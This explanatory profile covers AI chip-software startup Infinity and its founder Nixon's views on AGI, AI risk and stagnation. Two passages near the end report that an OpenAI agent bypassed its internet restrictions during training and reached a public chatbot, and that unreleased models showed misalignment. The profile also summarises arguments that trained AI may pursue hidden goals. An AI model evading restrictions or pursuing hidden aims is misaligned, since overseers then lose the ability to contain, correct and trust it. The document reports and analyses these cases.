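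Infinity reports that its matrix multiplications reached up to 92% of Corsair's theoretical peak within 10 hours of getting access to the hardware. The peak is the speed the chip would reach if all its arithmetic units were always busy, so 92% is very high. Within 10 days, the company had three models running end to end: Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma4.

The 92% applies only to matrix multiplication, the operation that chips like this handle best. The chipmaker, d-Matrix, points out in *Advancing Full-Model AI Inference on Corsair with Infinity* (2026) that measuring single operations is not enough, because a bottleneck anywhere in a model can slow down the whole. d-Matrix confirms that a complete version of Qwen3 runs on Corsair, but it does not repeat the 92% figure and attributes the timings to Infinity. Its chief executive, Sid Sheth, said in the August announcement that models were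 running "in days". Neither company's announcements give the figure a buyer would most want, the speed of a complete model on Corsair.

The 10-hour figure may also understate the job's difficulty. It doesn't include any preparation before Infinity got access to the hardware, and d-Matrix's engineers, who know the chip best, worked with Infinity on the project. Still, getting three complete models running on an unfamiliar chip in 10 days would be an achievement if it usually takes months or years, as Infinity claims.

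In August, Nixon went further and said that Infinity had built "a large part of an alternative to CUDA" within weeks. The published results don't support this yet. They cover inference for a few models on one new chip, whereas CUDA also supports training, scientific computing and many generations of Nvidia hardware.

### Funding and fees

Infinity announced on 20 July 2026 that it had raised $15 million in seed funding, usually a startup's first large investment. The round valued Infinity at $100 million including the new money, so the investors received about 15% of the company. They include the venture capital firms Touring Capital and Principal Venture Partners, executives at chip companies, researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Nixon himself. Vendrov has also invested. Infinity had 26 employees at the time, according to The Next Web.

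Infinity charges for results instead of selling licences. Nixon said that it generally receives about 20% of what a customer saves by not having to buy more computing power, based on the gain in throughput over an agreed baseline. For example, a customer who gets 34% more output from $10 million of chips avoids buying about $3.4 million of extra chips, so Infinity would receive about $680,000.

This ties Infinity's income to how well its software works, but the fee also depends heavily on the choice of baseline. If the same customer had agreed to the slow starting point in the Qwen3-8B test, the 14-fold gain would put the notional savings at about $133 million and the fee at about $27 million, for the same final speed. A sensible customer would insist on comparing Ignition with the best existing software, which is harder on a new chip because there may be none.

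Infinity says it already earns millions of dollars a year from "chip design partnerships". It has named only d-Matrix, which it calls its first live partner, and says it is in discussions with other large chipmakers. Either d-Matrix provides most of that income or Infinity has customers it has not named.

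## How does he see AI progress and its risks?

Nixon used to worry that people might lose control of advanced AI. He still takes some dangers seriously, but he now worries more that AI will advance too slowly to save people alive today from ageing and disease. He explained this view in two long podcast interviews in early 2026.

### How his views changed

Nixon told Manifold that by 2011 he was reading LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk. AI risk was one of his main reasons for studying uncertainty at Google Brain. An AI system may behave unpredictably in situations unlike those it was trained on, and a system that can tell when it is likely to be wrong could avoid some accidents. "I was worried that superintelligence may not be controllable," he told Emerson and colleagues in 2024, looking back on those years. In a 2019 essay from the same period, he and Vendrov valued recommender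 work mainly for its help with AGI alignment.

The research made him less worried. Nixon found it "very sobering" to see how limited the systems were, and came to expect AI that thinks faster than people but not much better. In mid-2022 Anthropic gave him early access to its model Claude through a Slack channel, and he decided AGI had arrived. In September 2023 his house hosted a gathering of effective accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible. The slogan of a 2024 hackathon there was "Give AGI to the people", according to Deep Tech Week's *Open Source AGI @ AGI House SF* (2024).

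Nixon said on Manifold that he doesn't take sides and still more or less identifies as an effective altruist. He argued that if the probability of doom is low, the most altruistic thing to do is to save everyone's life with superintelligence.

Manifold released its interview with Nixon on 12 February 2026. It was probably filmed in late January or early February, because Nixon says it is the beginning of 2026 and the interviewers mention remarks made at Davos, where the World Economic Forum meets each January. NET Society recorded its episode during the Winter Olympics in February. The interviews are at most a few weeks apart, so where his answers differ, Nixon is unlikely to have changed his mind in between.

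### Has AGI already arrived?

Nixon thinks the important word in "artificial general intelligence" is "general". Researchers used to train a separate model for each task, so a network that classified photographs could do nothing else. A foundation model is trained on an enormous range of text, and people can try it on almost any problem they can put into words. By this definition, AGI has existed since 2022. He thinks others keep changing the definition because they really use "AGI" to mean "the thing that kills everybody".

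He concludes that the fear of AGI was misplaced, because AGI came and people survived. He also argues that the labs cannot be racing to reach AGI first, because there is no finish line. In his view, they compete for customers while their models improve continuously. Others have also questioned the idea of a single decisive AGI, including Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett in *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a podcast from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends.

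Nixon's definition is reasonable, but it doesn't support his first conclusion. Stephen Hsu, the physicist who hosts Manifold, pointed out that safety researchers fear a different kind of AI, one that improves itself, far surpasses people and acts on its own aims. People survived the Claude of 2022, but that is little evidence about whether they would survive such an AI, whatever Claude is called. It is better evidence against those who feared much weaker systems. Nixon's example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse.

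Continuous progress can also be dangerous, because a model only slightly better than the last could be the first to get round its developer's controls. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent bypassed its internet restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

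### Why ideas are not the bottleneck

On NET Society, co-host Chris Furlong raised the common objection that a model trained on human text can only recombine what people already know. Nixon replied that recombination is a form of creativity and that image generators are already superhuman at it. Anyone can ask one for a blend of two things that nobody has combined before and get dozens of results.

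A creative idea has to be both new and valuable. Nixon thinks AI has made new ideas easy to produce, so the hard part is finding out which ones are valuable. Once there is a way to score ideas, a program can generate them, test them, keep the best and repeat. He pointed to AlphaEvolve, a Google system that works this way and has saved the company a lot of computing. Infinity applies the same method to chip software, and Nixon hopes to extend it to aircraft parts tested in simulation and to antibodies designed for one patient's tumour.

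Other researchers have had some success with similar methods. In *AI and Frontier Science Research*, Hsu says he published the first theoretical physics paper whose main ideas came from an AI model, in late 2025. His "generator-verifier" system has a model propose ideas and then checks them. He reports that it performs far better than a single prompt. In 2026, Nixon's house hosted a hackathon on an agent that rewrites its own model's parameters and the software around the model. AGI House SF's *Self Improving AI (SIA) Agents* (2026) advertises a 502% improvement at removing noise from measurements of gene activity, a task with a clear score.

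The method is only as good as the score, and Nixon's own work on calibration showed how much the choice of measure can change which method looks best. He described a related problem on NET Society when the hosts asked whether enough simulations could predict the future. Averaging more runs removes random variation but not a mistake built into the simulation. For n independent runs,

expected squared error = bias² + variance / n

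Suppose a simulated drug trial overstates a drug's benefit by 10 points on average, and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 50 points. One run has a typical error of about 51 points. Averaging ten thousand runs reduces the error to about 10 points, but more runs can't reduce it below the 10-point overstatement.

If evaluation is the bottleneck, AI should speed up mathematics and programming much more than medicine. A computer can check a proof in minutes and estimate how tightly an antibody binds to a tumour, but finding out whether the antibody harms patients still requires trials in people. This is awkward for Nixon because he most wants progress in medicine.

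He also blames scientists for holding the field back. In November 2022 Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that wrote scientific text, after critics showed that it invented facts and citations. Nixon said, wrongly, that nobody launched a substantial AI science project for about two years afterwards. In December 2023, for example, Google DeepMind announced FunSearch, which found new mathematical results by having a language model write programs and scoring them. Galactica's critics were also complaining about what Nixon calls the bottleneck, since the model produced plausible ideas with no check on whether they were true.

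### Is fear of AI a kind of religion?

Nixon thinks religion explains much of the fear of an AI apocalypse. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who did most to popularise the fear, first won readers partly by criticising Christianity. Nixon says many of those readers lost their faith and needed a new source of meaning, and that AI risk gave them an apocalypse and a heroic role in preventing it. He added on NET Society that Abrahamic religions, with their tradition of an end of days, prepare people for the idea of an AI apocalypse better than Chinese culture does.

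This may be good sociology, but someone who enjoys feeling like a hero may still be right about the danger. Nixon partly accepts this. He told Manifold that if the danger is real, wanting to save the world is "the most admirable thing". On NET Society, when Furlong dismissed the worriers as naive, Nixon defended them. He described a future in which science accelerates until people can no longer understand or control what is happening, and called many such expectations "relatively grounded".

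The same kind of explanation applies to him. He says his own community has a "creator complex", a different God complex from the saviour's. He also runs a company that benefits from enthusiasm about AI.

His objection about probability is more substantial. He calls arguments about existential risk a form of Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweighs everything else. Citing research by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, he says people cannot feel the difference between one chance in a thousand and one in a trillion, so any chance of extinction frightens them. But one in a thousand, the figure in his own example, is not tiny when the stake is everyone alive:

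8 billion people × 0.001 = 8 million expected deaths

A risk of that size would justify a lot of work even without counting future generations. Nixon concedes that intense concern is rational if the chance of catastrophe is substantial, so the disagreement is about how large that chance is.

Many safety researchers put the risk far above one in a thousand. Jesse Hoogland, whom Hsu interviewed in Manifold's *AI DOOM*, from the same documentary series, runs Timaeus, a research group that studies how a network's internal structure forms during training. He put his probability of doom at "10 to 90%". By doom he means anything from extinction to a small surviving population that never reaches humanity's potential. The range is too wide to be much of an estimate, but even its lower end is a hundred times the figure in Nixon's example.

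### The technical disagreement

Nixon also doubts disaster for a technical reason. He says Yudkowsky formed his ideas with an older kind of AI in mind, a program that searches for the most extreme solution to a literal instruction. Such a program might turn the whole universe into paperclips if told to make them. Modern models learn from human text and usually interpret instructions the way people mean them, so Nixon thinks Claude could run a paperclip factory perfectly safely. When he talked to Yudkowsky around 2017, he came away convinced that Yudkowsky did not understand gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's parameters during training.

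Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later made an argument about gradient descent in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They write that engineers grow modern AI rather than design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves well, but engineers cannot tell from those numbers what the system is aiming at. An AI could therefore understand perfectly what people want and still pursue something else. Engineers can correct the odd behaviour this causes in weak systems, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect that they would not get a second chance with a system much more capable than people.

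This answers Nixon's point about paperclips, since a system can understand an instruction without aiming to follow it. It does not show that training will produce such a system soon, or that engineers will miss the warning signs. Nixon's better argument is that progress will stall before AI becomes qualitatively smarter than people. He calls the doomers "the true dreamers" because they expect more from the technology than he does.

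His remarks on NET Society fit poorly with that argument. He said many people expected AI to match an elite AI researcher and improve itself within 9 to 12 months, and he saw some basis for the projection that automated research would produce hundreds of important technologies a year. One of the hosts recalled OpenAI announcing that AI had partly developed its latest model. The agent that AGI House SF promoted at its hackathon rewrites its own parameters, which is a small step in the same direction. All this is closer to what the doomers expected than to a plateau, though none of it is runaway self-improvement. The agent's advertised gain also came on a task with a clear score, where progress should be fastest according to Nixon's own theory.

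### Stagnation and ordinary death

Nixon's concern about slow progress predates the AI boom. In 2020 he and Richard Ngo, who later worked on AI governance at OpenAI, published *Thiel on Progress and Stagnation*, a compilation of more than 100 pages of the investor Peter Thiel's views. Nixon has since said that he wrote it, but apart from headings and a few marked passages, it consists of lightly edited quotations from Thiel's talks, interviews and writings.

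Thiel argues that since about 1970 progress has been fast in "the world of bits" (computers and software) and slow in "the world of atoms" (energy, transport and medicine). Travel got faster for centuries, then slower when Concorde retired in 2003. Grain yields rose 126% between 1950 and 1980 but only 47% over the next three decades. Thiel also says that US wages rose sixfold between 1932 and 1972, while the median wage has barely moved since 1973. Starting in 1932 makes the earlier growth look stronger, because that year was close to the bottom of the Great Depression. Thiel blames the slowdown on regulation, cautious institutions and a culture in which people no longer imagine a better future.

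*Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel’s Myth of Stagnation* (2025) replies that his idea of progress is too narrow, because small advances often combine into large changes, and the internet and AI are not trivial just because they are software. One heading in the 2020 collection, "AI is not making as much progress as people think", also looks wrong now, and Nixon no longer believes it.

He still accepts most of the thesis, and it shapes how he thinks about risk. On Manifold he proposed replacing "P(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity, with "P(life)", the probability that everyone lives. Either a catastrophe or a failure to cure cancer or ageing would lower P(life). He put his own P(life) at 10–15%. That figure seems to be the chance that most people alive today, or at least those his age, will avoid dying of ageing, which is easier to achieve than everyone living.

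Counting deaths from disease alongside deaths from AI is sensible, but P(life) leaves out when people die. Let r be the chance that AI kills everyone, and q the chance that medicine defeats ageing in time if AI does not:

P(life) = (1 − r) × q

Suppose r is 10% and q is 15%, so P(life) is 13.5%. Safety rules halve the risk of extinction to 5% but delay medicine slightly, so q falls to 14%. P(life) drops to 13.3%, and by Nixon's measure the rules do harm. Yet they remove a one-in-twenty chance that everyone dies early, including children who would otherwise have lived another 80 years. The measure counts a death next year the same as one in 2090, and gives no weight to people not yet born. A measure based on years of life would avoid the first problem and still count the benefits of curing disease.

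### Can anyone slow AI down?

Nixon's two interviews differ on whether AI progress can be stopped. On Manifold he said that by default the public and regulators would stop AI as they had stopped nuclear power, and that only competition with China was preventing this in the United States. On NET Society he said that "there's no controlling the progress anymore". These claims could both be true if rules delay the use of AI in hospitals and offices while research continues, and he did say that much of the economy could be automated but won't be. But he contradicts himself if he means that a shutdown is both likely and impossible.

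He argues that competition prevents any company from stopping. If one lab leads for six months, its rivals raise money, drop other projects and hire away the people who know how the leading model works. Their knowledge is worth more to a lab that lacks it than to the one that has it, so no monopoly lasts. If OpenAI and Anthropic both closed, Google and several Chinese companies would carry on.

Aaron Wright, another host of NET Society, suggested that a lab might keep its best model secret and use it to build the next one. Nixon replied that labs need to keep releasing models to raise capital. He used to think they held models back for about nine months, but now believed the delay was less than a month. His evidence for the nine-month delay was GPT-4, which he said OpenAI finished in September 2023 and released in March 2024. Both dates are about a year too late, since GPT-4 came out in March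 2023, and they are about six months apart.

His estimate of less than a month may have been fair in February, when Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing frequent small upgrades, but it was soon outdated. By August 2026 both were releasing some models to selected partners first and slowing the release of others, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", and the company paused some of its work.

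The September pause went further, as it covered tool-based use of OpenAI's most capable models as well as their training and evaluation, IANS reported. So a leading lab can stop work on its best models when something goes wrong, despite competition. Nixon's broader claim has held up better, as Axios noted in August that neither company was stopping and that the leading labs preferred to talk about "pacing".

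He also argued that careful testing inside the big labs matters little once anyone can download an equally good model. In February he said that open models had caught up, citing a model from the Chinese company MiniMax that he said beat Claude Opus 4.6 on a coding benchmark. One benchmark is weak evidence that the models are equally good. Even a few months' lead would give a lab time to find a dangerous ability first and warn others, though no single lab could stop it from spreading, so careful testing would matter more than Nixon allowed.
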